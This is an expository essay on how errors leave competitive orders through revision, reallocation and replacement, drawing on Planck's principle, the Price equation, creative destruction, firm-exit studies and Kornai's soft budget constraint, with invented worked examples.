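# Death, failure and turnover as error correction in competitive orders

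## How errors leave a competitive order: revision and replacement

Planck's principle is the view that a new scientific theory prevails mostly because its opponents die, and seldom because they change their minds. It is named after the German physicist Max Planck, who wrote in *A Scientific Autobiography* that a new truth wins because "its opponents eventually die, and a new generation grows up" already familiar with it, rather than by converting them. The German text was published in 1948 and the English in 1949, in *Scientific Autobiography and Other Papers*. The original, which Today in Science History sets beside the translation, is slightly more cautious. Planck used the verb *pflegt*, which describes what usually happens and leaves room for exceptions.

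The better-known saying that science advances one funeral at a time comes from the American economist Paul Samuelson, not Planck, according to O'Toole (2017) in *Adage*. Samuelson used the line in 1975 and attributed it to Planck. In the 1976 edition of his textbook *Economics*, he wrote that science progresses "funeral by funeral" in a passage on how long economists took to accept Keynes.

Markets, sciences and systems of states are all competitive orders, in which firms, ideas or rulers compete and no one plans the outcome. Mistakes leave such an order when people change their minds, or when the people who made them fail, retire or die and others take over. The share of mistakes removed in the second way matters a good deal for anything that changes how often people leave, such as a bailout, a term limit or a longer working life.

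### Planck's own case

Planck drew his lesson from a dispute about heat. In his 1879 doctoral thesis, he argued that nothing can completely reverse the conduction of heat, and that entropy, whose total increases in every natural process, captures this irreversibility. Hermann von Helmholtz probably never read the thesis, Gustav Kirchhoff disapproved of it, and Rudolf Clausius, whose work it built on, did not answer Planck's letters. Later, a school called Energetics treated the flow of heat from hot to cold as exactly analogous to a weight falling to the ground. Planck thought this was plainly wrong, but he could not get a hearing against the authority of Wilhelm Ostwald, Georg Helm and Ernst Mach.

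Planck's account of how the quarrel ended fits the principle rather badly. He says the Energeticists lost because Ludwig Boltzmann explained the growth of entropy from the statistical behaviour of atoms. He calls his own contribution superfluous and names no opponent whose death decided the matter. Although he doubted that opponents convert, he had himself changed sides on a related question. He was somewhat hostile to atomic theory for years, but dropped that attitude in 1900, when he needed Boltzmann's link between entropy and probability to give his new radiation formula a physical meaning.

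Planck also became an older scientist who resisted a new idea. In 1905 Albert Einstein proposed that light itself consists of particle-like quanta. Capellmann (2016), in *The Development of Elementary Quantum Theory from 1900 to 1927*, recounts that Planck and the vast majority of his contemporaries rejected the idea up to 1925, and some of them for longer. At a meeting in Salzburg in 1909, Planck objected that Maxwell's equations still described radiation completely. The objection was reasonable, because measurements assigned wavelengths to light and nobody could see how independent particles would produce interference. People who resist a correct idea can find it hard to tell their resistance from healthy caution.

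One career proves nothing either way, and historians and economists have since tested the principle on far larger samples, with mixed results.

### Terms

The table gives an example of each term. The market and state examples are invented. The science examples come from Planck's life, except the one for reallocation.

| Term | Meaning | Market | Science | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | A belief, method or policy that does worse than an available alternative | A shop chain assumes that its customers will never buy online | Physicists hold that heat passes from hot to cold just as a weight sinks | A king believes that printing money costs the realm nothing |
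| Incumbent | Someone who already holds a position of influence | The chain, the largest in the country | Ostwald, whose authority Planck could not get past | The king |
| Exit | An incumbent's loss of its position through failure, retirement, removal or death | The chain goes bankrupt | Kirchhoff dies and leaves his Berlin post vacant | The king dies |
| Revision | A member drops an error and stays | The chain opens a web shop | Planck gives up his hostility to atomic theory | The king stops the presses |
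| Reallocation | Members stay, but resources and influence move from the mistaken to the less mistaken | Shoppers drift to a rival, and the chain shrinks but survives | Students move to a rival professor, and the first keeps his chair | Parliament takes over the treasury, and the king keeps his throne |
| Replacement | A mistaken member leaves and a different one takes its place | An online shop takes over the bankrupt chain's trade | Planck, whose thesis Kirchhoff had disapproved of, takes the post in 1889 | His daughter, who thinks otherwise about money, succeeds him |

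An entrant is a newcomer who can take over influence from incumbents, as the online shop and the daughter do. "Error" is the hardest of these terms to define. Losses eventually reveal errors in a market, and experiments eventually reveal them in physics, but long after a ruler has gone, people still dispute whether the ruler's policy failed.

### The Price equation

The Price equation, from evolutionary biology, offers a way to work out how much correction came from revision and how much from replacement. George Price published it in 1970, followed in 1972 by a wider version meant for "selection in general" and not only for genes. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (Frank, 2012) derives the equation in a few lines.

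Take a group at two dates and a trait z, such as a firm's costs, or a 1 for holding some error and a 0 for not holding it. Write q for a member's share of the group at the first date, and q′ for the share of the later group that traces back to that member. The member's fitness w is q′ divided by q, the factor by which its share grew. Write z′ for the later value of the trait in whatever traces back to the member, and Δz for z′ − z. Then:

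change in the average of z = Cov(w, z) + E(w·Δz)

or, written as sums over all members:

change in the average of z = Σ (q′ − q)·z + Σ q′·(z′ − z)

The proof starts from the change in the average, Σ q′z′ − Σ qz. Adding and subtracting Σ q′z gives the two sums. The first term is selection, the covariance between fitness and the trait, which is positive when members with more of the trait gain share and negative when they lose it. The second term is the change within members, weighted by each member's final share. Biologists often call it transmission, though Frank stresses that it includes everything other than selection.

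In another invented example, two bakeries split a town's bread market evenly. One bakes a loaf for 10 coins and the other for 6, so the average cost is 8. A year later the higher-cost bakery has cut its cost to 9 and its share has fallen to 40%, which brings the average down by 0.8 to 7.2. Selection accounts for 0.4 of the drop, because a tenth of the market moved from a cost of 10 to a cost of 6. Change within members accounts for the other 0.4, because a bakery with 40% of the market saved a coin a loaf. In the terms of the table, half the correction is reallocation and half is revision. If the higher-cost bakery had closed and left the town to its rival, its fitness would have been zero and the whole drop, from 8 to 6, would have counted as selection.

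The split between revision and reallocation is partly a matter of convention. Frank also gives a second version, which applies the shift in shares to the later values of z and weights the change within members by their old shares. The bakeries' total is still 0.8, but revision now accounts for 0.5 and reallocation for 0.3. Frank sees uses for both versions. Economists who break down an industry's productivity have to make a similar choice, so a figure for the share of progress "due to" failing firms always depends somewhat on that choice.

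It depends even more on what one counts as a member. If a firm drops a bad strategy by sacking the director who devised it, this is revision when the members are firms, since the same firm has corrected itself and stayed, but replacement when the members are directors. The equation can represent both because the change within each member can itself be split into selection among its parts and change within them, and so on at each lower level. Much of what looks like an organisation learning may be turnover among its parts.

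Price's original version has no place for newcomers, because everything at the later date must trace back to something at the earlier one. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Generalization of the Price Equation for Evolutionary Change*, removed the restriction with a more general equation that allows for migration. Frank gives a simplified form. If a share p of the later group consists of entrants, then:

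change in the average = (1 − p)·(selection + change within members) + p·(entrants' average − old average)

If a third bakery opens, bakes at 7 and takes a fifth of the trade, while the other two divide the rest 40 to 60 as before, the average falls by 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 1, or 0.84. The last term, the new bakery's contribution, is easy to overlook, but it is the one that matters for Planck's principle, because the rising generation are also new entrants.

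The value of the Price equation is disputed. Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues compared it to the footballer's advice that to win you must score more goals than the other side, which is always true but no help. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, answers that a child learning the game needs to know exactly that, and that the equation is meant to define selection, not to forecast. Frank had called it a mathematical tautology years before the critics did, and still thinks it useful. Because the equation is an identity, it holds whatever caused the change, so a large selection term does not show that exit made anyone better informed.

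*Quantifying the selective, stochastic, and complementary drivers of the institutional evolution* (2022) applies the equation to the rules of online communities and describes the second term, which covers everything outside selection, as "stochastic forces". That label can be misleading, because the term would also include a community deliberately rewriting a bad rule, which is revision rather than chance.

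The equation also covers only one step. Each further step requires new information about who left and who changed, so following an error over decades takes a model with explicit rules.

### A toy model

The model here is an illustration, with invented numbers. A share x of a group's members hold an error. Each year a share d of all members leave, mistaken or not, and entrants fill the empty places; a share r of the mistaken members who stay drop the error; and a share e of the entrants hold it. Next year's share is then:

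x(next year) = (1 − d)(1 − r)·x + d·e

This is Frank's formula with p = d and a selection term of zero, because everyone is equally likely to exit. All correction must therefore come from revision or from the difference between entrants and the old group.

Let r be 1%, d 3% and e 10%. A 3% rate of exit corresponds to an average stay of about 33 years, roughly a career. The share in error settles at d·e divided by 1 − (1 − d)(1 − r), which is about 7.6%, and the gap to that level halves about every 17 years. Without exit (d = 0), the halving time rises to about 69 years, but the share in error tends to zero because no entrants bring in new errors. If exit continues but entrants copy the incumbents (e = x), exit corrects nothing and slightly slows the decline in error. The halving time becomes about 71 years, because some of the members who leave would have revised had they stayed, while their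 successors start with the old group's beliefs.

Share of members in error, starting from 80%:

| Year | 3% exit, 10% of entrants in error | No exit | 3% exit, entrants copy incumbents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 20 | 40% | 65% | 66% |
| 50 | 17% | 48% | 49% |
| 100 | 9% | 29% | 30% |
| 200 | 8% | 11% | 11% |
| 300 | 8% | 4% | 4% |

The group with turnover and better-informed entrants has the lower error share for about 235 years, after which the group that nobody leaves does better. Few real errors go undisturbed for that long, so the early rows probably matter more, but the crossing shows that exit can raise error as well as lower it. In any given year, turnover lowers the error share only if e is smaller than (1 − r)·x, meaning that entrants are wrong less often than the members who stayed and had a chance to revise. With these numbers the break-even point is an error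 share of about 10.1%, below which each replacement on average adds slightly more error than it removes.

The case for exit also depends heavily on r being low. If nobody ever left but 4% of the mistaken revised each year instead of 1%, the error would again halve in about 17 years, and it would keep falling towards zero. In this model exit is a slightly less effective substitute for changing one's mind. Whether people, firms and governments revise at nearer 1% or 4% a year is an empirical question, and there is no reason to expect the same rate for all of them.

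### When replacement corrects errors

The plainest condition, from the copying case, is that entrants must differ from the people they replace. Planck took this for granted, since his new generation grows up with the truth. But incumbents commonly teach, examine and appoint their successors. When Planck entered a prize competition at Göttingen, he won second prize and nobody won first. The faculty's written decision withheld approval of his remarks on a law of Wilhelm Weber, a professor there. Planck had sided with Helmholtz in a dispute with Weber, and believed that this was why he was denied first prize. Siding with Helmholtz also won him goodwill in Berlin, which later gave him Kirchhoff's post. He got in despite views that Göttingen rejected because the gatekeepers disagreed among themselves. If he had had only one faculty to please, e might have stayed much closer to x.

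Exit also corrects errors better when the members who leave are the mistaken ones. Suppose that entrants copy the group, nobody ever revises, and 3% of the members in error leave each year while everyone else stays. The share in error, x, then falls by 0.03·x·(1 − x) each year. Selective exit can therefore correct an order in which nobody learns anything, provided that some members were right to begin with. If everyone is wrong, x is 1 and stays there, because newcomers copy the same mistake. Gardner makes the general point that selection needs variation in a trait, and that this variation must go with differences in fitness. Bankruptcy comes closer to meeting the second requirement than old age does, since old age removes the mistaken and the correct alike.

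Even indiscriminate exit can do more than the toy model allows if the person who leaves had the power to hold others back. In the model, members have equal weight and don't influence each other. Real incumbents edit journals, own distribution networks or command the police, and can raise e and lower r for everybody else. Planck complained that the standing of Ostwald, Helm and Mach made it impossible for him to be heard. The death of one such person can open up a field by much more than one vacancy. Pierre Azoulay and two fellow economists reported roughly this after studying the unexpected deaths of 452 life scientists. Physics World's *Science flourishes when leading researchers die, Hippocratic oath for scientists* describes their study.

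The remaining condition is that useful knowledge survives the people who held it. By the same arithmetic, if every member knows a valuable technique, 3% leave each year, only half of the entrants have learned it, and nobody learns it afterwards, the share who know it falls from 100% to 75% in about 23 years and continues towards 50%. Indiscriminate exit removes truths as readily as errors, so the outcome depends on what newcomers know. Writing knowledge down helps less than one might hope. Planck spent years in the 1880s working out the consequences of entropy for chemical equilibrium, and learned only later that the American physicist Josiah Willard Gibbs, who was still alive, had already obtained the same theorems, some of them in a more general form.

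## Firm failure and creative destruction

Exit is easier to see in markets than in other competitive orders, because a failed firm leaves creditors, empty premises and a date of failure. The economist Joseph Schumpeter gave the best-known account of how such failures go together with progress, and introduced the term creative destruction in his 1942 book *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy*. In *Creative Destruction*, from the third edition, Schumpeter (1950) described an economy that new goods, production methods and forms of organisation keep rebuilding from the inside, destroying the old structure as they go. He thought economists paid too much attention to price competition between similar firms, when department stores, mail-order houses and supermarkets threaten a neighbourhood shop more than another shop of the same type does.

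Schumpeter added two qualifications. He wrote that this kind of competition "disciplines before it attacks", so a firm with no visible rival may still improve for fear of one. Counting failures misses the changes that firms make under this threat of exit. He also argued that many firms perish in the process that could have lived on "vigorously and usefully" if they had survived one particular storm. He therefore defended some cartels and price agreements during depressions, while conceding that an all-pervading cartel system might sabotage all progress.

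### Selection without foresight

Schumpeter's entrepreneurs act on purpose, but the American economist Armen Alchian argued that a market can favour good practice even if nobody in it reasons well. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), he began with a problem in the textbook assumption that firms maximise profit. Under uncertainty, every action has a range of possible outcomes, and no firm can tell beforehand which action will earn the most. Firms are still selected by their results, since those with positive profits survive and those with losses disappear, whatever the reasons behind their choices.

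In Alchian's illustration, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads they have picked at random, and only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving, and an observer might mistake their luck for wisdom. If the petrol moves to another road, the pattern of travel changes without any traveller changing course. Alchian applied the same reasoning to wages. Suppose real wages rise and every businessman says, truthfully, that he does not adjust his workforce. Firms that happen to use less labour relative to capital now have lower costs and survive more often, so the average ratio of labour to capital falls. In the Price equation, this fall is entirely due to selection, with no change within firms.

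The test is also lenient. Profit goes to firms that are better than their actual competitors, even if none of them tries hard, so a market cannot remove an error that every firm shares. Survival is weak evidence of merit, because a very old firm may only have been lucky. Alchian illustrated this with an example from the French mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the players are level again. Alchian reported that about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years, and a dozen or so after a thousand if their heirs carried on. The arithmetic gives closer to 80 and 8, but the conclusion is the same.

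Selection improves an industry only if successful behaviour persists and spreads. Alchian argued that it spreads by imitation, which he treated as the economic counterpart of heredity. In his account, firms copy whatever successful firms have in common, and sometimes innovate by copying imperfectly. The economist Sidney Winter objected that Alchian had not explained how successful behaviour lasts or passes from firm to firm. If a firm makes money by a fluke this year and does something different next year, its rivals' bankruptcy preserves nothing useful.

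### Aghion and Howitt's growth model

Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt turned Schumpeter's idea into a mathematical theory of growth in 1992. In their basic model, one firm at a time has the best version of a product that the rest of the economy uses. Other firms hire researchers to find a better version. Each innovation multiplies productivity by a factor γ (the step size), and the innovator takes over the market until another firm finds a better version.

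Innovations arrive at random. If n people do research and each has a chance λ of success per year, the arrival rate is λn. After many years t, about λnt innovations have occurred and productivity has grown by a factor of γ to the power λnt. The average growth rate, in logarithms, is therefore:

growth = λn × ln γ

The same arrival rate determines how long an incumbent can expect to last. With interest rate r and yearly profit π, an innovation is worth

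V = π / (r + λn)

because the owner discounts future profit both for time and for the chance of losing it all. Workers choose between production and research, and in the steady state both pay the same, so the wage equals λ times the value of the next innovation.

In a hypothetical economy, 100 skilled workers either do research or produce goods. Each researcher has a 0.6% chance of success per year, each innovation raises productivity by 20%, the interest rate is 5%, and profit equals a quarter of the production wage bill. Research and production offer the same expected pay when about 17 people do research and 83 produce. The next innovator's profit will then be 0.25 × 1.2 × 83.3, or 25 times today's wage. Dividing by the interest rate plus the yearly chance of displacement (0.05 + 0.10) makes the innovation worth about 167 wages, and a 0.6% chance of that is worth one wage. An innovation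 arrives every ten years on average, so growth is 0.1 × ln 1.2, or about 1.8% a year. The risk of displacement reduces the value of an incumbent's position from 20 years' profit to less than seven.

The prospect of being displaced thus reduces the reward for innovating. Firms can still do too much research, because an innovator gains the profit its predecessor loses, while society gains only the improvement. They can also do too little, because later innovators build on earlier work without paying for it. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2001), in *Aggregate Productivity Growth*, note that growth in this model can be faster or slower than optimal.

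In Aghion and Howitt's basic model, incumbent firms never improve their own products. An outsider who innovates gains a whole stream of profit, while the incumbent would gain only the difference between the new stream and its existing one, so the incumbent does no research. This follows from the model's assumptions, but it describes American firms poorly. Aghion and Howitt shared half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for the theory. The other half went to the economic historian Joel Mokyr, who, as The India Forum's *Innovation as Destiny* recounts, studied why Europe developed the beliefs and institutions that made continuous innovation possible.

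### Inertia and adaptation

The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued, most fully in 1984, that established organisations struggle to copy newcomers because the qualities that keep an organisation alive also make it hard to change. Customers, investors and regulators prefer organisations that perform reliably and can account for what they do. Reliability depends on standard routines and settled goals that persist from day to day, and these resist change. Competition therefore favours inert organisations. Trying to change a core feature, such as the mission or the main technology, raises the risk of failure because it discards working routines before new ones exist. On this view, populations of organisations change mostly because new organisations replace old ones.

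In Kelly and Amburgey's (1991) account of the theory, age, size and standard routines make a structure more reproducible, which increases inertia and makes attempts at core change rarer. In *The evolution of inertia*, Hannan, Pòlos and Carroll (2004) later proved a formal version, in which the median level of inertia in a closed population rises over time. The pressure towards inertia is stronger where organisations are more intricate and harder for their own members to understand. A closed population has no entrants, so the theorem covers the sorting of incumbents but not the newcomers on whom replacement depends.

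The case for adaptation starts from the fact that firms can think ahead, trying things out, comparing results and dropping bad plans before acting on them. Kelly and Amburgey tested Hannan and Freeman's theory on American airlines and found that older carriers were less likely to change their core features, as the theory predicts, but that changing did not necessarily harm a carrier's chances of survival. The second result is a problem for Hannan and Freeman, whose argument depends on change being dangerous as well as rare.

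Adaptation also makes exit less reliable at removing the weaker firms, because a firm halfway through a good reorganisation can look worse than one that is doing nothing. Levinthal and Posen (2007), in *Myopia of Selection*, simulated this with an NK model. In this model a firm makes N choices and the payoff of each depends on K of the others, so improving one part can make another worse. Each firm searched for better combinations by a fixed strategy, and selection removed firms partway through the search according to their performance at that point. Levinthal and Posen then used later performance to judge how well selection had chosen. Selection made more mistakes among firms whose strategies produced erratic results, and it could favour a steadier type of firm with lower average performance in the long run.

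This is a simulation, so it cannot show how often the mistake occurs in real markets. It does give a second reason for inertia to spread, besides the preferences of customers and regulators. Markets might come to contain many dependable firms partly because promising ones failed after a badly timed bad year. Selection is also slow, since founding, failure and reorganisation all take time. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*, the introduction to a journal's special issue, warns that the firms visible at any moment may be far from the pattern that selection would eventually produce.

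### Dividing up productivity growth

Economists have tried to measure how much of an industry's progress comes from replacement by splitting its productivity growth into parts, much as the Price equation does. The usual version comes from Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan. Let P be the industry's average productivity at the first date, s a plant's share of the industry and p its productivity, with a prime for the later date and Δ for the change. Then:

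ΔP = Σ s·Δp + Σ Δs·(p − P) + Σ Δs·Δp + Σ s′·(p′ − P) − Σ s·(p − P)

The first three sums cover plants present at both dates. The first measures productivity improvement within plants, weighted by their old shares. The second measures the movement of share towards plants that were already more productive than average. The third is a cross term, which is positive when the plants that improve also gain share. The fourth sum covers entrants and the fifth covers plants that have closed. An entrant raises average productivity if it is more productive than the old industry average, and a closure raises it if the plant was less productive than that average.

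In the previous section's example of three bakeries, the one that cut its cost ended with 32% of the market, the cheapest with 48% and the newcomer with 20%. Their average cost fell by 0.84 coins. The table compares the parts of that fall with the results for multifactor productivity (output relative to all inputs together) in US manufacturing from 1977 to 1987.

| Part | Bakeries: coins off the average loaf | US manufacturing: share of productivity growth |
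|---|---|---|
| Within plants | 0.50 | 48% |
| Between plants | 0.32 | −8% |
| Cross term | −0.18 | 34% |
| Entry | 0.20 | 26%, entry and exit together |
| Exit | 0 (nobody closed) | included in the line above |

The cross term is negative for the bakeries because the one that improved also shrank. In manufacturing it is large and positive, and it can't be clearly assigned to either revision or reallocation because it arises only when both occur. Using average shares over the period instead of starting shares removes the cross term and raises the within share to about 65% and the between share to about 10%, while entry and exit stay at about 25%. The contribution of turnover is therefore fairly stable, but the rest of the split depends on which shares are used.

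Foster and colleagues found that entry and exit contribute more to productivity growth over longer periods, which give selection and learning more time to work. Similarly, entry and exit account for 15–20% of the jobs created and destroyed in a year, but about 40% over five years. Studies of annual changes will therefore show a larger role for learning by incumbents, and a smaller one for replacement, than studies covering decades.

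The contribution of entry and exit to productivity growth also varies by industry. In a later study of American retailing in the 1990s, Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan found that the entry and exit of stores accounted for nearly all of the growth in labour productivity. Many of the new stores, however, were branches of large national chains that replaced independent shops. A count of stores treats these branches as newcomers, even though they belong to incumbent firms expanding at the expense of other incumbents.

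### Growth from incumbents

None of these figures measures creative destruction directly, because a surviving plant may be improving its own product or taking a rival's customers with a better one. Garcia-Macia, Hsieh and Klenow (2016), in *How Destructive is Innovation?*, tried to separate these two sources of growth from each other and from a third, the invention of wholly new products. In slides from 2017 they gave the Boeing 777 as an example of the first two, because it improved on Boeing's own 747 and took business from the Airbus A340.

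They had no direct record of which products displaced which, so they inferred it from employment in all private American firms outside farming between 1983 and 2013. In their model, a firm's workforce depends on how many products it has and how good they are. Each period, the owner of a product may improve it. If the owner doesn't, another incumbent may take the product over with a better version, and if no incumbent does, an entrant may. These three sources of growth affect employment differently. If all growth came from creative destruction, and quality had no effect on a firm's size, most growing firms would double their number of products and most shrinking firms would lose half of theirs, so employment would change in large jumps. In the data, very large changes in employment are rarer than a model dominated by creative destruction implies, and small changes suggest that firms steadily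 improve what they already sell.

Garcia-Macia and colleagues estimated that creative destruction, by entrants and other incumbents, accounted for about 25% of growth, and attributed most of the rest to incumbents improving their own products. They inferred from the small share of workers in firms less than five years old that entrants' overall contribution was modest. The version published in *Econometrica* in 2019 has the same main conclusions. The 25% happens to match the entry and exit figure for manufacturing, but the two measure different things, since a plant can close without a competitor displacing its products, and a surviving plant can displace a rival's products.

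The estimate depends on the model. Firms also grow and shrink for reasons unconnected with innovation, such as a change in local demand, and the model attributes these movements to innovation of some kind. It also depends on the rule that firms count as incumbents after five years. Amazon, founded in 1994, is an incumbent from 1999, so most of its effect on bookshops is classed as competition among established firms. And if Schumpeter was right about threats, incumbents would not have made some of the improvements to their own products without the danger of losing them. Even so, established American firms seem to do most of their own correcting, contrary to what the Aghion–Howitt model would lead a reader to expect.

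### How long companies last

Older firms should die more often if organisations grow more rigid with age while the world keeps changing, and less often if they grow more reliable. Madeleine Daepp, Marcus Hamilton, Geoffrey West and Luís Bettencourt tested this in *The mortality of companies* (2015), using more than 25,000 publicly traded North American companies from 1950 to 2009. They found that a company's risk of disappearing in a given year was roughly constant, regardless of how long it had been listed. The typical half-life was about a decade, whatever the line of business.

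A ten-year half-life means that about 6.7% of companies exit each year. One in 32 lasts fifty years and about one in a thousand lasts a century, so about 24 out of 25,000 would reach 100 even if no company were better at surviving than the others. In the toy model of the previous section, raising the exit rate from 3% to 6.7% would cut the time error takes to move halfway to its final level from about 17 years to about 9, as long as entrants are better informed.

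Constant mortality doesn't support either prediction about age, although the two effects may cancel out. The finding also covers only listed companies, which have already survived their early years. Among businesses in general, young ones die much more often. About a fifth of new American establishments close within a year and about half within five years. Leaving the stock exchange doesn't always mean failure, either. Companies in Daepp and colleagues' data most often left through a merger or acquisition, and a buyer may want a company because it does something well. Counting every disappearance as a corrected mistake would therefore greatly overstate how much correction takes place.

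### What exit selects for

Foster and colleagues report from several studies that low productivity helps predict which plants close, even among plants of similar size and age. But a firm leaves the market because it loses money, and low productivity is only one reason for that. Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and Chad Syverson examined the difference between productivity and profitability in 2008. Most data record a plant's revenue but not its physical output, so the usual measure of productivity mixes efficiency with price.

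Suppose two concrete plants each spend 100 coins on inputs. One makes 12 tonnes and sells them at 8 coins a tonne because it has rivals nearby. The other makes 10 tonnes and sells them at 11 coins a tonne because it is the only plant in its valley. The first takes in 96 coins and the second 110, so the first loses money and closes, even though it is more efficient. Anyone who measures productivity by revenue will record that the market removed the less productive plant.

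Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson separated the effects of efficiency and demand on plant survival by studying eleven nearly uniform products, including concrete, white bread, sugar and plywood, for which the data recorded physical quantities. Both efficiency and strong demand helped plants survive, and demand mattered more. Efficient plants tended to charge lower prices, so measures based on revenue had understated the effects of both efficiency and demand on survival. New plants also charged less than established ones, so earlier studies had probably understated entrants' contribution to productivity.

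Exit therefore removes inefficient producers more often than efficient ones, but with exceptions. It is less clear how many of these exceptions are errors. When a bakery closes because its bread tastes bad, the market has corrected a real mistake, though one that loaves per worker would not measure. But a plant may survive because its valley has no other supplier, not because it did anything right. Profit rewards both product quality and a lack of local competitors. Blackwood, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Macro and Micro Dynamics of Productivity*, compared two common revenue-based measures in American manufacturing and found that they had similar relationships with survival, so choosing between those two would not show how many of the exceptions are errors.

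Selection can also work on who holds the money, without any firm closing, as when a bad investor loses capital to a better one.

### Falling business dynamism

Turnover in the American economy has fallen for decades. New firms made up around 13% of all firms with employees at the end of the 1970s and around 8% in the 2010s, and the movement of jobs between firms also slowed. Garcia-Macia and colleagues found that the contributions of entrants and of creative destruction to growth fell from 1983–1993 to 2003–2013, while that of incumbents rose.

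Ryan Decker, John Haltiwanger, Ron Jarmin and Javier Miranda found in 2020 that turnover had fallen mainly because firms had become less responsive to differences in productivity, not because markets had become calmer and there were fewer mistakes to correct. The differences themselves had not shrunk. A productive firm added fewer workers than a similarly productive firm would have added in the 1980s, and an unproductive one shed fewer. For error correction this is worse than a low exit rate, because it weakens the link between a firm's mistakes and its loss of ground to competitors.

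The pandemic interrupted the trend. Americans filed about 3.5 million applications to start a business in 2019 and more than five million a year from 2021, and monthly applications stayed above 400,000 through 2025. Most applicants never hire anyone, but Decker and Haltiwanger found that the number of new employers also rose, including in high-technology industries. Exits have since risen too. S&P Global Market Intelligence counted at least 717 bankruptcies among larger American companies in the first eleven months of 2025, about 14% more than in the same months of 2024 and the most since 2010.

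A burst of entry need not raise productivity immediately. In *Chaos Before Order*, Cunningham, Pabilonia and colleagues (2022) explore the hypothesis that innovation first brings a surge of start-ups, then a period of experimentation in which firms' productivity levels diverge and productivity growth may fall, and then a shakeout that raises productivity growth. The bankruptcies of 2025 could be the start of such a shakeout, but they could equally be the result of higher interest rates on companies that had borrowed when rates were low. The number of filings alone is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

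## What happens when failing firms are kept alive

A firm that loses money stays open as long as someone covers its losses. Often a government, a bank or a parent company does, and the firm keeps its workers, premises and customers while it repeats whatever mistake caused the losses. The Hungarian economist János Kornai called this problem the soft budget constraint.

### Kornai's Hungary

In 1968 Hungary's communist government stopped giving most state firms detailed production orders and told their managers to earn profits instead. Kornai noticed that losses still carried almost no penalty, because the state covered them and hardly any firm closed. He and Ágnes Matits later compared state firms' profits before and after taxes and subsidies. The state took so much from profitable firms and gave so much to the others that a firm's original profit had little to do with the profit it ended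 up with.

Kornai (1986) wrote in *The Soft Budget Constraint* that a firm's budget constraint softens when another institution, typically a paternalistic state, pays for spending that the firm's earnings don't cover. The help can come as subsidies, tax exemptions or cheap credit. The more likely the firm thinks this help is, the softer its constraint, so a constraint can be soft even in a year when nobody is rescued.

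Suppose a manager can spend 100 coins on a new factory that has an even chance of returning 160 or nothing. On average the factory loses 20 coins. If the manager believes that the state will cover a failure with probability s, the firm's expected gain is:

0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × (1 − s) × 100

This is positive whenever s is above 40%, so a manager who thinks there is an even chance of rescue will build the factory. The manager also has less reason to economise when an input becomes expensive, or to drop a product nobody wants. If Schumpeter was right that the threat of competition disciplines firms, a soft budget constraint makes firms less likely to revise what they do, as well as less likely to be replaced.

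Kornai (2014), in *The Soft Budget Constraint*, a retrospective with the same title as his 1986 article, argued that a single bailout does not create the syndrome. He also objected to economists who applied the idea only to socialist firms.

### Why a lender keeps paying

Communist governments had promised full employment, which gave them an obvious reason to support failing firms. In *Theories of the soft budget-constraint* (1996), Maskin wanted an explanation that did not depend on ideology. He and Mathias Dewatripont had already built one in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (1995), in which a bank that cares only about profit ends up paying for bad projects.

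These numbers are invented, but they satisfy the model's conditions. A good project costs 1 and returns 1.3 a year later. A bad project costs 1, is still unfinished after a year, needs another 1, and then returns 1.5. The person who starts the project knows which type it is, but the bank finds out only after lending.

A bad project loses 0.5 over two years, so no bank would knowingly fund one. After the first year, though, the bank can't recover the 1 it has already lent. If it stops, it gets nothing, but if it lends another 1, it gets back 1.5, a gain of 0.5. Even if the bank threatened to stop, both it and the borrower are now better off if it continues.

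Entrepreneurs can foresee this. Suppose those with bad projects each gain 0.2 in salary and reputation if the project is finished and lose 0.1 if the bank stops it halfway. They will apply for a loan if they expect a second one to finish the project. If 100 people apply and 80 have good projects, the bank makes 24 on the good projects and loses 10 on the bad ones. It still makes 14, so it keeps lending. If it could commit to stopping bad projects, the other 20 people would stay away and it would make 24.

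Suppose that the first bank has only 1 to lend, so a second bank must provide the next loan. A finished bad project sells for 4 or nothing, and the first bank can raise the chance of getting 4 by supervising the project. Raising that chance to *a* takes effort worth (8/3)·*a*². A single bank that financed the whole project would choose a 75% chance. Its expected revenue would be 3, and subtracting 1.5 for effort leaves the return of 1.5 used above.

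The second bank cannot see how well the first one supervises. If it expects a 75% chance of a successful sale, it needs 1.33 of the 4 to break even. The first bank then keeps only 2.67, so its best choice is to supervise just enough for a 50% chance. Knowing this, the second bank needs 2, which lowers the first bank's best choice to 37.5%. The second bank then needs 2.67, the chance falls to 25%, and the second bank needs the whole 4. No terms let the second bank break even, so nobody makes the second loan, and people with bad projects do not apply.

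Dispersed lenders can thus carry out a threat to stop funding a bad project when a single lender can't, because they are worse at monitoring a half-finished project. Dewatripont and Maskin add that a larger number of creditors find it harder to agree on a rescue. In their model, a lender's spare money matters rather than its total size, and a state that can print money has the most. A state that also counted the entrepreneurs' private benefits would refinance bad projects even more readily than a profit-seeking bank.

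The same discipline can stop good projects that take a long time. Suppose that capable entrepreneurs could also choose a project that costs 1 in each of two years and then returns 3. Its profit of 1 is well above the 0.3 from a quick project, but after one year a bank can't tell it from a bad one. If small banks assume that unfinished projects are bad, they refuse to refinance them, capable entrepreneurs choose quick projects, and the banks never see evidence against their assumption. With large banks, capable entrepreneurs may all choose slow projects. An economy can settle into either pattern, but the gain per applicant, leaving out private benefits, is about 0.46 when large banks fund slow projects and 0.24 under small banks, even though the large banks also pay for the bad projects.

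The model assumes, without explaining why, that a large bank could not deter bad projects by refusing a few rescues and gaining a reputation for toughness. Maskin acknowledged this important gap.

Maskin also reviewed a model by Ilya Segal in which a firm stays inefficient on purpose. Suppose a monopolist can earn 2 by making a free investment. Without the investment it loses 1, but the public still gains 8 from its output, so the government is willing to pay up to 8 to keep it running. If the monopolist can bargain for half of that, it ends up with 3 after its loss, so it is better off not investing. With many competing firms this strategy fails, because none of them can count on being rescued.

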